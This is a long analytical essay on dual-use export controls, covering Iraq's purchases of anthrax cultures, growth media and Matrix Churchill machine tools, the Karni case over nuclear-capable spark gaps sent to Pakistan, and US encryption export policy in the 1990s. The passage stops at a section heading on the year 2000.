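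TSMID also bought growth media, the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said that the media it imported in 1988 was for hospitals, which use it to identify infections. The inspectors compared this claim with Iraq's own figures, as described in FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of UN reports by the Federation of American Scientists:

| | Hospital use | TSMID's imports in 1988 |
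|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Under 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | 0.1 to 1 kg, because opened media spoils quickly | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| Types | A wide range | A few, not including those hospitals use most |

The hospitals, using 200 kg a year, would have needed 195 years to use all the media, which the manufacturer guaranteed for four or five years. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. A mistake might have explained the quantity or the packaging, but it could hardly have explained both as well as the choice of media suited to producing anthrax and botulinum toxin.

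The inspectors inferred Iraq's offensive biological programme largely from purchases and interviews, before any Iraqi official admitted to it. When they presented their findings to Iraq in February 1995, it repeated its earlier denials. On 1 July it admitted that an offensive programme had run from April 1986 to September 1990. It did not admit to filling weapons until August, after General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the military industries, left the country.

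Inspectors could not verify the use, destruction or loss of about 2,160 kg of growth media, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, a policy research group. That equals more than ten years of hospital consumption, though only about 6 per cent of the 1988 imports. The White House used the same figure in its case against Iraq before the 2003 invasion. After the invasion, American search teams found no stocks of biological weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed its agents and the related documents itself, so missing records could explain the gap as easily as a hidden store could.

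### Machine tools from Coventry

Machine tools cut or shape metal. The same lathe can make parts for cars or for shells, depending on the tooling fitted to it and the computer program that runs it. Matrix Churchill, based in Coventry, had made machine tools for many years when an Iraqi-controlled company bought it in 1987.

Two of Matrix Churchill's contracts later led to a prosecution, which HM Customs & Excise described in *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996). Industrias Cardoen, a Chilean arms company, ordered machines that would go to Iraq to make fuses for shells. An Iraqi state establishment ordered others for a project called ABA, which made parts for multiple rocket launchers. In both cases the licence applications stated a civilian use, and officials granted the licences on that basis.

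A committee from the Department of Trade and Industry, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence reviewed such applications against the government's guidelines on sales to Iran and Iraq. By then, part of the government had good reason to doubt that the tools were for civilian use. On 30 November 1987 the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had reported that Iraq was using British machine tools to produce munitions, and had named the company, though with the two words of its name reversed. According to Lobster's *Export or Die*, Richard Scott, the judge who later investigated the affair, thought the committee would have refused the licences if it had known what was in the report. The Defence Intelligence Staff knew about the report and expressed misgivings, but the trade continued.

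From August 1988, as the war with Iran ended, British junior ministers agreed to interpret the guidelines more liberally, which allowed exports of machine tools that Britain had previously refused. MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam* reports that the ministers told neither Parliament nor the customs service, which was responsible for prosecuting illegal exports.

The intelligence services had a source inside the company, its director Paul Henderson. He handed over a bundle of blueprints in October 1989 and information about ABA in March 1990, but nobody connected the two. HM Customs & Excise maintain that he never disclosed that his firm's contracts were for military production. Their account partly defends their decision to prosecute him, but it also records that in 1989 their investigators saw an intelligence report about the exports at issue in that prosecution and missed its significance.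 Officials destroyed the report as a matter of routine in May 1990.

The case began after West German authorities warned in March and May 1990 that Iraq was diverting Matrix Churchill machines to military use. Customs officers visited the company in June, found signs of illegal exports in its records, and charged Henderson and two colleagues in February 1991. The prosecutors argued that the machines, tooling and programs together were specially designed for military production. If that argument failed, they would rely on the programs and some of the tooling, which made up a considerable part of the value.

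Alan Clark, then trade minister, met the machine tool makers' association in January 1988. He later said in a written statement that his remarks there concerned machines for general engineering. But under cross-examination at the trial on 5 November 1992, he in effect accepted that the manufacturers might well have concluded that they need not state the true use on their applications. This undermined the charge that the exporters had deceived the government. The prosecution gave up, and on 9 November the judge directed the jury to acquit.

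The Attorney General announced an inquiry the next day. Its terms of reference, held by The National Archives, covered exports to Iraq from December 1984 to August 1990. Scott published his report in February 1996.

### Unchecked claims and unwelcome warnings

The sale to the University of Baghdad in 1986 looks mainly like a failure to check. The buyer was real, the order was small and the use was plausible. The Defense Department wrote in 1992 that Iraq's biological programme had probably begun in the late 1970s, but that does not show what a licensing officer knew in 1985. A visit to the university might have found nothing wrong. To catch the deception, an official would have had to ask which scientist wanted the cultures and where they would be kept, then send someone back a year later to check whether they were still there.

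Commerce had less excuse in August 1988, when it approved the export of 33 cultures to Iraq's Ministry of Trade. A trade ministry does not do microbiology, so unless the application named a laboratory, Commerce did not know who the end user was. Iraq had also used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and, that same year, against Kurdish civilians. That was a reason to doubt the Iraqi state's assurances, though it did not prove that Iraq had a biological weapons programme. The United States approved the sale while it still treated Iraq as a useful counterweight to Iran.

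Britain had specific warnings, and there is some dispute about why they had so little effect. Scott concluded that William Waldegrave, the Foreign Office minister involved, would not have given way on the licences had he known the true state of the intelligence. On that view, the main fault was that reports did not reach the people making the decision. Clark's evidence points to another fault, because a minister who leaves exporters free to disguise the use of their goods has little interest in better intelligence about it. Both faults probably contributed. Inspections and better filing would have helped with the first but done little to restrain a government that wanted the sale. A second department with the power to object and a Parliament that knows the policy are more useful protections against that.

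### A weapon defined by its purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not list forbidden germs. Under Article I, a country breaks the treaty if it makes, acquires or keeps biological agents or toxins of a kind and amount that disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes cannot justify. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile ends. The drafters had little choice, because a vaccine maker may need the same organism as a weapons laboratory, and banning the organism would have stopped the vaccine work too.

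Article III forbids members to help anyone obtain what Article I prohibits, while Article X commits them to share biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A sale of anthrax cultures can fall under either Article III or Article X, depending on what the buyer intends to do with them.

An official can look up the kind and amount of an item. That was enough to judge the growth media, because the amount could be compared with what hospitals use, but it was little help with the cultures. Bacteria multiply, so a single live sample can start a vaccine or a weapon, and 58 samples would not be unusual for a university department. The licensing officer therefore had to judge the buyer's intent, and companies that make DNA to order now face much the same problem with their customers.

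The convention did not help that officer answer it. Iraq signed in 1972 but did not ratify until June 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, and the convention has no inspectorate. The inspectors who compared the drums of growth media with the hospital figures got their powers from the Security Council, which had imposed inspections on Iraq after the war.

### New rules after 1990

Shipments of cultures to Iraq reportedly stopped in February 1989, when stricter American rules took effect. A larger change followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. On 13 December President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which introduced the catch-all controls. A Commerce Department speech, *"Catch All" Controls*, traces them to the discovery that Iraq had used low-level dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The White House statement,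 published by the American Presidency Project, says the initiative placed worldwide controls on 50 chemicals. Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* explains that it also required licences for whole chemical plants and for any goods going to an organisation publicly named as doing work of proliferation concern. On 13 March 1991 Commerce published three rules to carry out the initiative.

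The catch-all control would have made little difference in the two cases that caused the most scandal, because the anthrax cultures and the machine tools already needed licences, and officials granted them. The control matters more for unlisted goods such as growth media, where an order for hospital use in 100 kg drums would have been a warning sign.

The initiative also did not settle what happens when policy favours a sale. In the same announcement, Bush approved supercomputer sales to Brazil and India, with safeguards meant to keep the machines in civilian use. The Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq* objected that the Brazilian machine was going to an aircraft company that had helped Iraq develop long-range missiles.

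The United States also needed other suppliers to adopt similar rules. A presidential statement in Public Papers of the Presidents (1991) describes US efforts to get the Australia Group to adopt biological export controls. The group then had 20 members and had started with controls on chemicals. In the early 1990s it agreed common lists of pathogens, toxins and the equipment for producing them. After that, a buyer turned down by one member would need a licence to get the same culture from another.

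The Nuclear Suppliers Group did something similar in 1992 with its guidelines for dual-use equipment, including machine tools. Members should refuse a sale if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a nuclear weapons programme. They should consider whether the goods suit the stated use, and whether that use suits the buyer. A trade ministry ordering bacteria would fail the second test. In a history of nuclear trade controls, Stewart argues that governments chose voluntary measures over a treaty partly because their priority was extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Stewart also argues that the resulting improvements were too limited for the problem.

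Britain took the longest to change its export law. Scott recommended a comprehensive review of export licensing (Harwood 1997, *Emergency Reform*), and Parliament passed a new Export Control Act in 2002, twelve years after the West German warning.

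## Two hundred electrical switches ordered for a hospital, 2003

In the summer of 2003, Asher Karni, an electronics dealer in Cape Town, arranged to buy 200 American switches for a customer in Pakistan. The controls that governments adopted after the discoveries in Iraq were already in force. The purchase order named a South African hospital as the end user. American agents knew this was false before the manufacturer shipped anything, because an informant in South Africa was sending them Karni's emails.

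The switches were triggered spark gaps, which release a powerful electrical pulse at a precisely controlled moment. Hospitals use them in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones. They can also detonate nuclear weapons. They cost $447 each, according to *Export Enforcement*, a set of slides by Shimon, a Commerce Department agent. An American exporter needed a licence to send them to Pakistan, but not to South Africa for medical use. An order for a South African hospital therefore never reached a licensing officer, and only the companies that handled it could question it.

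### How the order reached the manufacturer

Karni's customer was Humayun Khan, who owned a trading company in Islamabad called Pakland. He was not related to A. Q. Khan, the scientist who sold Pakistan's nuclear technology abroad, and he worked through separate channels.

Karni and Humayun Khan had already traded in oscilloscopes, instruments that display electrical signals and can help in testing nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005), Khan told Karni that the oscilloscopes were under US export controls and warned him not to reveal where they were going. A New York firm sold Karni one oscilloscope but balked at an order for 36 more after he told the firm to keep quiet about the end user, as The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of oscilloscopes ... and proliferation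 risks* recounts from court papers. The firm became suspicious without a tip, but Karni went to another supplier.

In June 2003 Khan asked for spark gaps made by PerkinElmer in Salem, Massachusetts. Karni approached the company's French sales representative, who quoted a price but told him that the switches required a US export licence. Karni would also have to certify that they would stay in South Africa and would not serve any nuclear purpose. He forwarded these conditions to Khan on 12 June and declined to go on. According to an investigation by the reporter Mark Schapiro, which Talbot (2005) introduced in *The Middleman*, Khan asked Karni on 17 June to try another source and offered to supply end-user information, saying this was a "genuinely medical requirement", and Karni replied "WILL DO" nine hours later.

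He turned to Giza Technologies, a dealer in Secaucus, New Jersey. His office told Giza that the switches were for Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto. Giza's purchase order dates from about 1 August, according to a Commerce Department order in the Federal Register (2005).

By then the government knew about the deal, because an anonymous informant had called the Commerce Department's hotline in July. Special agent John McKenna says in PBS's *Underground Market* that the informant's reports were accurate and came almost daily. He says the agents at first thought the goods might be going to Pakistan, India or even North Korea. The agents approached PerkinElmer, which agreed to disable the switches before shipping them.

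PerkinElmer sent the first batch to Giza on 29 September. A few days later Giza shipped 66 switches to Cape Town, listing them as electrical equipment for a hospital in Soweto, according to Fox News' *Arrest Ties Pakistan to Nuke Black Market*. Karni repackaged them and sent them through Dubai to Islamabad, where they arrived on 21 October. Agents tracked the package all the way. If they had stopped it in New Jersey, they would have had a weaker case, because Karni could still have said the switches were for Soweto. The switches no longer worked, so the agents could safely wait until he sent them to Pakistan.

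### Who could have noticed, and when

| Fact | PerkinElmer | Giza | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Cape Town dealer backed out when told to certify the use | June, at the French sales office | No sign that it knew | July or later, through the informant |
| One hospital was supposedly buying 200 switches | About 1 August | By about 1 August | The number in July, the hospital soon after |
| Hospitals usually order five or six | Before the order came | No sign that it knew | When PerkinElmer told the agents |
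| The hospital had no lithotripter | By asking the hospital | By asking the hospital | By asking the hospital |
| The switches were going to Pakistan | Probably when the agents approached it | No sign that it knew | July, as a strong suspicion |

PerkinElmer had the most evidence, but it arrived in different places and under different names. Karni made the June inquiry to the company's French office, and an American dealer placed the August order in Massachusetts. Neither the Justice Department nor the Commerce Department mentions any warning from the French office to the factory. The tip also came before the purchase order, so nobody can know whether PerkinElmer would have stopped the sale without it.

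Giza knew the goods were leaving the country and which hospital was supposed to receive them. It may not have known how many switches a hospital needs. Prosecutors had not charged Giza when Fox News reported on the case in January 2004, and Giza's president later told Schapiro, through a spokesperson, that the company had been cleared.

A telephone call to the hospital would have exposed the lie. Lloyd Thompson, a urologist at Baragwanath, told Schapiro that the hospital bought its first lithotripter in November 2004, more than a year after the order. It had never bought anything from Karni. But a call to a number supplied by the buyer could have made the lie more convincing. When the shipper asked Karni about the end user, he invented a company, Mask Technology, and a contact there named Lamar de Wet. The company's only employee was Karni's assistant, who told a caller that de Wet was "away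 on business". A check on an end user is of little use unless the contact details come from somewhere other than the order.

Seema Gahlaut, an export control researcher at the University of Georgia, said there was a "fifty-fifty" chance that the deals would have stayed hidden without the informant. Her guess may be too low. The government had no licence application to review, the French representative's questions had only made Karni change supplier, and the remaining safeguard was a sales office noticing that an order was too big. The informant could supply Karni's own messages about the real destination. Schapiro never established who the informant was. Karni's former employer had investigated his private deals and was in a legal dispute with him over his dismissal, and its lawyer said he would "like to think" the tip came from the company.

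### The arithmetic of 200 switches

A hospital normally orders six switches at a time, so 200 would fill orders for 33 hospitals, and the first batch of 66 would fill orders for 11. A single hospital ordering six every year would take more than 33 years to go through 200. Even six a year would be a lot, since each switch can fire hundreds of thousands of times in a lithotripter. Baragwanath had no lithotripter, so it could not have used any of the switches.

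Iraq had tried something similar. It sought 120 spare switches along with some lithotripters, at least 100 more than the machines would ever need, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Dept. of Mass Destruction*. A UN inspector said that each bomb of the type Iraq was designing required 32 switches. At that rate, Karni's order would have been enough for six bombs, though Pakistani designs may need a different number. In his defence, Humayun Khan told Schapiro that a country like Pakistan could not order "200 bombs", but that figure assumes one switch per bomb.

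The price was also odd. At $447 each, the 200 switches would have cost $89,400, and Schapiro reports that Karni stood to make about $80,000. If both figures are right, Khan was paying nearly twice the manufacturer's price. A hospital would have had little reason to pay that much, but neither PerkinElmer nor the government could see what Khan was paying until the informant or a search produced the correspondence.

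The quantity test worked here because the purchase order named one hospital. A medical distributor with 35 customers could have good reason to order 200 switches, and an official would then have to check the customers. Karni could also have split the purchase into 34 orders of six or fewer, under the names of different hospitals, and each would have looked normal. PerkinElmer might still have noticed the total, because it was one of the few companies in the world that made the switches, but only if somebody there added up sales across dealers and countries.

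The IAEA had a better method in Iraq in the 1990s. When the health ministry asked for small numbers of the switches, inspectors checked the use of every one. Mark Gwozdecky, the agency's spokesman, said that a hospital could get a new switch only by sending back the old one. Under that rule, a hospital could not build up a surplus, whatever it said it needed. But the IAEA had inspectors in Iraq and could control the supply, whereas PerkinElmer had no such power over a dealer in Cape Town.

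### One conviction and one fugitive

On 11 December 2003 South African police searched Karni's office while American agents searched Giza's. Three weeks later Karni flew to Denver for a skiing holiday, and agents arrested him at the airport. In September 2004 he pleaded guilty to five felonies. The guideline range was 87 to 108 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 because he had helped the investigators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* barred him, Khan and Pakland from US exports until August 2015.

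Khan did not stand trial in the years that followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Pakistani Businessman Indicted for Trafficking in Nuclear Detonators and Testing Equipment* (2005) announced the charges against him, and the bureau's *Major Cases List* (2006) listed him as being in Pakistan more than a year later. He called himself a scapegoat and said somebody else had ordered the equipment in his name. Unnamed law enforcement officials told the Los Angeles Times that the State Department had stopped agents from going to Pakistan to interview him, for fear of offending an ally.

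Karni's conviction does not show what the switches were for. Prosecutors had to show that he exported them without a licence, which would have been a crime even if they were going to a Pakistani hospital. His emails prove that he hid the destination. The evidence that the switches were meant for weapons is the quantity ordered, the false hospital and Pakland's history of supplying Pakistan's weapons programmes. Those are good reasons to suspect the Pakistani military, as Schapiro did, but in 2005 Commerce officials were still trying to find out who would have received the switches.

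### A. Q. Khan's network

On 4 October 2003, while Karni's first batch was on its way to Cape Town, American, Italian and British agents intercepted a German freighter, the BBC China, in the Mediterranean as it carried parts for a uranium enrichment plant in Libya. A. Q. Khan had arranged the sale. He had learned about gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. He later led much of Pakistan's enrichment work and sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

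Anyone who orders a complete enrichment plant reveals its purpose. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a study of past cases, found that governments seeking weapons had little success in buying whole plants and sought parts, drawings and materials instead. A. Q. Khan's middlemen divided the work in the same way. A Malaysian engineering company, which denied wrongdoing, made metal components, and businessmen in South Africa took an order for a plant to be built near Johannesburg and sent to Libya. An official who sees only a precision metal part can mistake it for ordinary industrial work. The order can also go through a dealer in another country, so that the maker's paperwork never names the final customer.

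The quantity test would have been much less use against this network. Karni claimed that one hospital wanted all 200 switches, so anybody could compare the order with what a hospital would need. An official looking at one of the network's consignments would have had to know about those in other countries to see that the components together would make an enrichment plant. The countries involved also had weak controls, and Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, concluded that Malaysia and South Africa had not implemented theirs adequately. As in Karni's case, the breakthrough came from outside the licensing system. The seizure of the ship led investigators to the rest of the network, and A. Q. Khan publicly admitted his role in 2004.

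### Pakistani buyers since 2018

Demand for triggered spark gaps continued after Karni. In 2018 an American court convicted Kenneth Chait of conspiring to export them without a licence, though the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* (2019) does not name the destination. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) temporarily denied US exports to a Pakistani company called Business World and five men.

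The best-documented recent case shows how quickly buyers can replace a company the government has identified. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* traces a group of traders in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates through shipping data, company registers and website records. In March 2020 the Commerce Department put Pegasus, an Emirati trading company, on the Entity List for trying to obtain American goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pegasus had also falsified documents and given false information during an end-use check. Commerce listed Pegasus's main Pakistani customer, NESTACC, on the same day.

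A company called Odyssey received its Emirati business licence that May. One of its shareholders was the registered manager of Pegasus. From April 2021, Odyssey sent more than 80 shipments to Genesis, a Pakistani company that shared a building and an executive with NESTACC. Commerce listed Odyssey in February 2022, and a third supplier, Taantu, was formed in March. Taantu sent Genesis more than 40 shipments in the second half of that year and had no other recorded customer. Neither Taantu nor Genesis was on the list in June 2023.

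Commerce took about 21 months to list Odyssey, while the traders had a new company within a month. The shipping data do not show where the goods ended up, so the evidence that they reached the nuclear programme is partly circumstantial. The evidence linking the companies is much stronger, and a supplier could have found many of the links in public records, though not by comparing the name "Taantu" with the Entity List. The Wisconsin Project therefore recommends that Commerce concentrate on the people who set up these companies.

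### Do supply controls stop a determined state?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scholar, argued in 2014 that most centrifuge programmes had succeeded largely without foreign supply. If he is right, stopping shipments matters less than officials tend to assume, because a country with competent engineers can make the equipment itself and could build a bomb even if licensing officers judged every order correctly.

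Defenders of controls reply that controls delay weapons programmes. A country that has to make its own parts will take longer and may get them wrong, and a secret buyer risks exposure with every order. A count of programmes that succeeded at home shows that foreign supply was often unnecessary, but not how much sooner they would have succeeded with it. It also leaves out governments that never started because they expected to fail. Defenders still need to show how long the delay was and that somebody used the time, for instance to negotiate.

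Pakistan's history gives some support to each side. The restrictions did not stop it from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, yet Pakistani traders were still paying middlemen for foreign equipment more than twenty years later, most likely because buying abroad remained easier or produced better equipment than making everything at home. If so, controls can raise the cost of a weapons programme and slow its growth, but cannot end it.

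Libya was far more dependent on its suppliers. It had tried to buy an enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, and it agreed to give up its weapons programme in December 2003, about two months after the seizure of the BBC China. The seizure was probably not the only reason, since Libya was already negotiating with Britain and the United States. But because Libya had ordered its plant from abroad, it was much less able to continue when the shipments stopped than a country with its own centrifuge industry.

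## How the United States stopped licensing most encryption exports, 1992 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1992 the United States still licensed most encryption exports as if they were weapons. By the end of 2000, American firms could sell encryption of any strength to almost any private customer abroad.

Licensing officers had less evidence of a buyer's intentions with encryption than with the hospital switches, where the number ordered showed that the buyer was lying. A buyer can make unlimited copies of a program, or of an AI model's weights, so the size of an order reveals little. Banks and armies also both use encryption to keep their messages secret, so a customer could state that purpose truthfully and still be the one American intelligence most wanted to monitor.

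### Why encryption counted as a munition

In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) trace the policy of licensing encryption exports to the years after the Second World War, when nearly all the buyers of serious encryption equipment were governments. The State Department put encryption on the US Munitions List, and it stayed there long after banks and computer companies had begun to need it.

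Which list a product was on made a large practical difference, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains. Congress had requested the study, and 13 of its 16 authors held security clearances. For dual-use goods, the Commerce Department had to decide within a deadline, give specific grounds for a refusal and consider whether foreign firms sold something equivalent. For munitions, the State Department could take as long as it needed and refuse a licence on general grounds, and no court could review its decision. It sometimes kept its reasons secret because they rested on classified information.

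A munitions licence also named the actual customer. That suited a maker of fighter aircraft, but software companies sold through dealers and often did not know who the final users were.

From the 1980s, the State Department moved some products to the Commerce Department's list, including programs that only confirm a user's identity or detect tampering. Products built solely for banking transactions could have encryption of any strength. Officials came to sort other exports by key length, type of customer, and whether the government could get the key.

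### The 40-bit agreement of 1992

In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reached an agreement with the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Companies could export mass-market programs with little delay if the programs used either of two RSA methods with a key of no more than 40 bits. To check a program, the State Department sent the manufacturer test data and a random key. If the program returned the correct encrypted text, it qualified without anyone having to ask who would use it.

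The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The same agreement generally limited the keys that two computers use to set up a connection to 512 bits. Those keys work on a different mathematical principle and must be much longer to give the same protection.

For stronger products, usually with 56-bit keys, officials looked at the customer. They generally approved sales to banks, because the world's financial system needed protection, and to firms under American control. The second category was hard to apply. One multinational had customer support offices in China at a site owned by a Chinese company. The rule did not easily cover the site, which delayed the installation of encryption, and intruders apparently copied its computer files. Another American company was still waiting after more than a year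 for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had told it that approval would be a formality.

The government also tried to make the customer's identity matter less. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, a standard with 80-bit keys under which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys. In 1995 it offered easier export of 64-bit software on similar terms. If officials could later read a suspect's messages with a court order, they would not have to predict at the time of sale who would become a suspect. But few buyers adopted Clipper. A foreign government or a careful criminal had good reason to choose a product without this feature, and so did an honest company that did not want Americans holding its keys.

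### The arithmetic of key length

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. Each added bit doubles that number. Someone without a shortcut must try the keys one by one, and on average will find the right one about halfway through.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72,000 trillion. A full search for the longer key therefore takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long on the same equipment. The 56-bit length mattered because the Data Encryption Standard (DES) used it. The US government had adopted DES in 1977, and companies around the world used it.

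Researchers and campaigners set out to show how little protection the shorter keys gave:

| Date | Key | Who searched, and with what | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40-bit | A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with one $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
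| June 1997 | 56-bit | Volunteers, with thousands of ordinary computers linked over the internet | About 3 months |
| July 1998 | 56-bit | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, with a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit | The same machine, together with volunteers' computers | About 22 hours |

The student's computer tried 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key, the length DES used, would have taken about 2,750 years. The National Research Council therefore judged in 1996 that DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another ten years, since only very well-funded organisations could break it.

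That forecast proved wrong within two years. The council had noted that computer speed doubles about every 18 months, and at that rate a 65,536-fold increase takes 24 years. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation designed chips that only tested DES keys. Its machine tried about 90 billion keys a second, more than 100,000 times the student's rate, for roughly three times the price. A regulator who sets a threshold by looking at general-purpose computers can badly misjudge what specialized hardware will do.

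A longer key adds almost no work for the user. By the late 1990s customers expected 128-bit keys, which have 2⁷² times as many possible values as 56-bit keys, too many for anyone to search. Export rules that allowed only 40 or 56 bits meant that US companies had to offer foreign customers a weaker product that was no cheaper to make.

### The case for the controls

Intelligence officials expected encryption to spread, and they told the National Research Council that their ability to intercept messages would decline in the long run whatever they did. The controls were meant to delay that decline and to give the government a detailed look at each new product before it went on sale.

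Delaying the spread of encryption helped the agencies choose which messages to record. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a passing message for recording. If few people encrypt, the encrypted messages stand out and the agency can keep them all, but if many people do, the recordings fill the available storage, even when each message would be easy to break. The agencies therefore had reason to worry about widespread encryption by people of no interest to them, and a licensing system that correctly identified and approved every honest customer would still have damaged their work.

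Police worried instead that, even with a court order to tap a suspect's telephone or seize a computer, they might get nothing they could read if the suspect used strong encryption. The council, which wanted looser controls, accepted that this would seriously harm some prosecutions. In 1996, President Clinton warned that criminal organisations could use exported encryption to threaten the safety of Americans at home and abroad.

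Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, think the government stressed crime partly because publicly discussing spying on friendly countries was awkward. They argue that this choice weakened the government's position. Its proposals moved toward what the police wanted, court-ordered access to particular messages. The intelligence agencies lost enthusiasm because they needed to collect messages in bulk and in secret.

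Supporters could also argue that the controls had worked, since much of the traffic that the agencies intercepted was unencrypted and American products dominated the world market. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had delayed the spread of encryption, though it could not say by how much. But few people used encryption inside the United States either, where no law restricted it, so a general lack of interest in security probably accounted for some of the unencrypted traffic.

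### Foreign products and lost sales

Industry mainly argued that customers could get comparable products from suppliers outside the controls, which is known as foreign availability. By March 1996, Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide in its ongoing survey, including American ones. The company said foreign products seemed about as good as American ones.

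The National Research Council looked more closely and was less impressed. The company had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10 per cent of them. Even the brochures showed serious faults. One manual advised users to choose an invented word of six to eight letters as the key, and the program ignored capitalization. Eight letters give about 209 billion possible keys (26⁸), less than a fifth as many as a 40-bit key. A British product accepted a one-character key. The council did not think comparable American security products were any better on average. A reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

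Most of the foreign products were also separate security programs. Ordinary users wanted encryption inside their word processor, browser or email, and a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software that offered it. Major governments, by contrast, built their own systems and did not need American ones. Foreign availability was therefore a strong argument that export controls could not keep encryption from determined buyers, but a much weaker argument that they could not keep it from ordinary users, whose habits mattered most to the intelligence agencies.

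Estimates of lost sales were even less reliable. One trade association cited known losses of $160 million in 1993, while another estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. A third predicted that in 2000 the industry could lose up to $6 billion in sales of encryption products and up to $60 billion in sales of the computer systems that went with them. The estimates varied widely partly because people disagreed about what to count. If a foreign customer rejected an office program and its encryption was one of several reasons, the loss might be counted as the whole price of the program or as nothing. Some customers never asked American firms for bids, so the firms could not know which sales they had lost. The council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100 and thought such figures were a poor basis for policy.

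The effect on Americans was easier to show. Making two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold the one with weak encryption everywhere. Netscape, which made a popular web browser, sold a strong version in American shops but offered only a weak one for download, because foreigners could download it too. Most of its American users downloaded the weak version. The FBI itself told the council that export controls may have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States.

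The National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended allowing free export of 56-bit DES and quick export of stronger products to a list of approved companies. These companies would certify that they would use the products only for their own business, prevent transfers to anyone else, and give officials readable text in response to a lawful request. The council expected them to keep their word because most would have assets in the United States that a court could reach. This was a conventional end-use promise with unusually good enforcement, but it would have worked only for large companies.

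### A licence in return for a plan, 1996

The government did not adopt this scheme. On 30 December 1996 it moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the new rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

Companies could now export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop or market key recovery products, which the rule defined as those that let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. A company had to submit a business plan with milestones, and the bureau checked its progress every six months before renewing the permission, so officials were judging the seller's future conduct at least as much as the buyer's.

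Moving encryption exports to the Commerce Department might have given industry its best legal argument, since the department normally had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. Clinton ruled out that argument by determining that encryption exports could do harm even when such products existed. He added that courts and the public could not examine the question without exposing classified information. This made some sense, because the NSA might know that a well-regarded foreign product was easy to break and would not want to reveal it. But nobody outside the government could check whether that was true of any particular product.

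Exporters soon complained that Commerce was slower and more demanding than the State Department had been. For some destinations, Commerce required an end-use certificate, which State had not. In September 1998 Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration dropped that requirement for encryption in *Encryption Items* (1998), which responded to comments from 45 organisations and individuals.

### Exemptions by line of business, 1998

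The same September rule let banks and other financial institutions in listed countries receive encryption of any strength without a key-recovery plan. They could use it for their own financial business and to communicate with customers, but not to carry messages between customers.

In December the government extended this approach to other trades. The rule in the Federal Register (1998) created License Exception ENC, which allowed companies to export without applying for a licence if they met its conditions. It freed 56-bit products from the key-recovery plans and allowed encryption of any strength for these groups:

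| Customer | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Foreign subsidiaries of US firms | Internal company use only |
| Insurers | Listed countries and their firms' branches elsewhere |
| Health and medical users | No foreign military medical bodies, and no foreign biochemical or drug manufacturers |
| Online merchants | Buying and selling only; no government users and no sellers of munitions |

All these exports needed a technical review first, and none could go to the seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. The rule contains no reason for leaving out drug and biochemical manufacturers. The most likely reason is that these firms can make biological or chemical weapons, and American intelligence wanted to be able to read their messages. Only ten years earlier, Iraq had bought growth media on the pretext that it was for hospitals.

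Some limits on use were easier to enforce than others. Software for an online shop could be built to handle little besides orders and payments, but an insurer received general-purpose software, which an employee could also use to encrypt messages unrelated to insurance. For some sales, the government relied on reports made afterward. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* lists a requirement to report military and government users of certain products every six months.

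In the same year, the Clinton administration persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only if its keys were no longer than 64 bits. This implied that members would control anything stronger, which would have greatly weakened the argument that foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere. But each member applied the list at its own discretion, and some had never restricted encryption at all.

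### The end of most licensing, 2000

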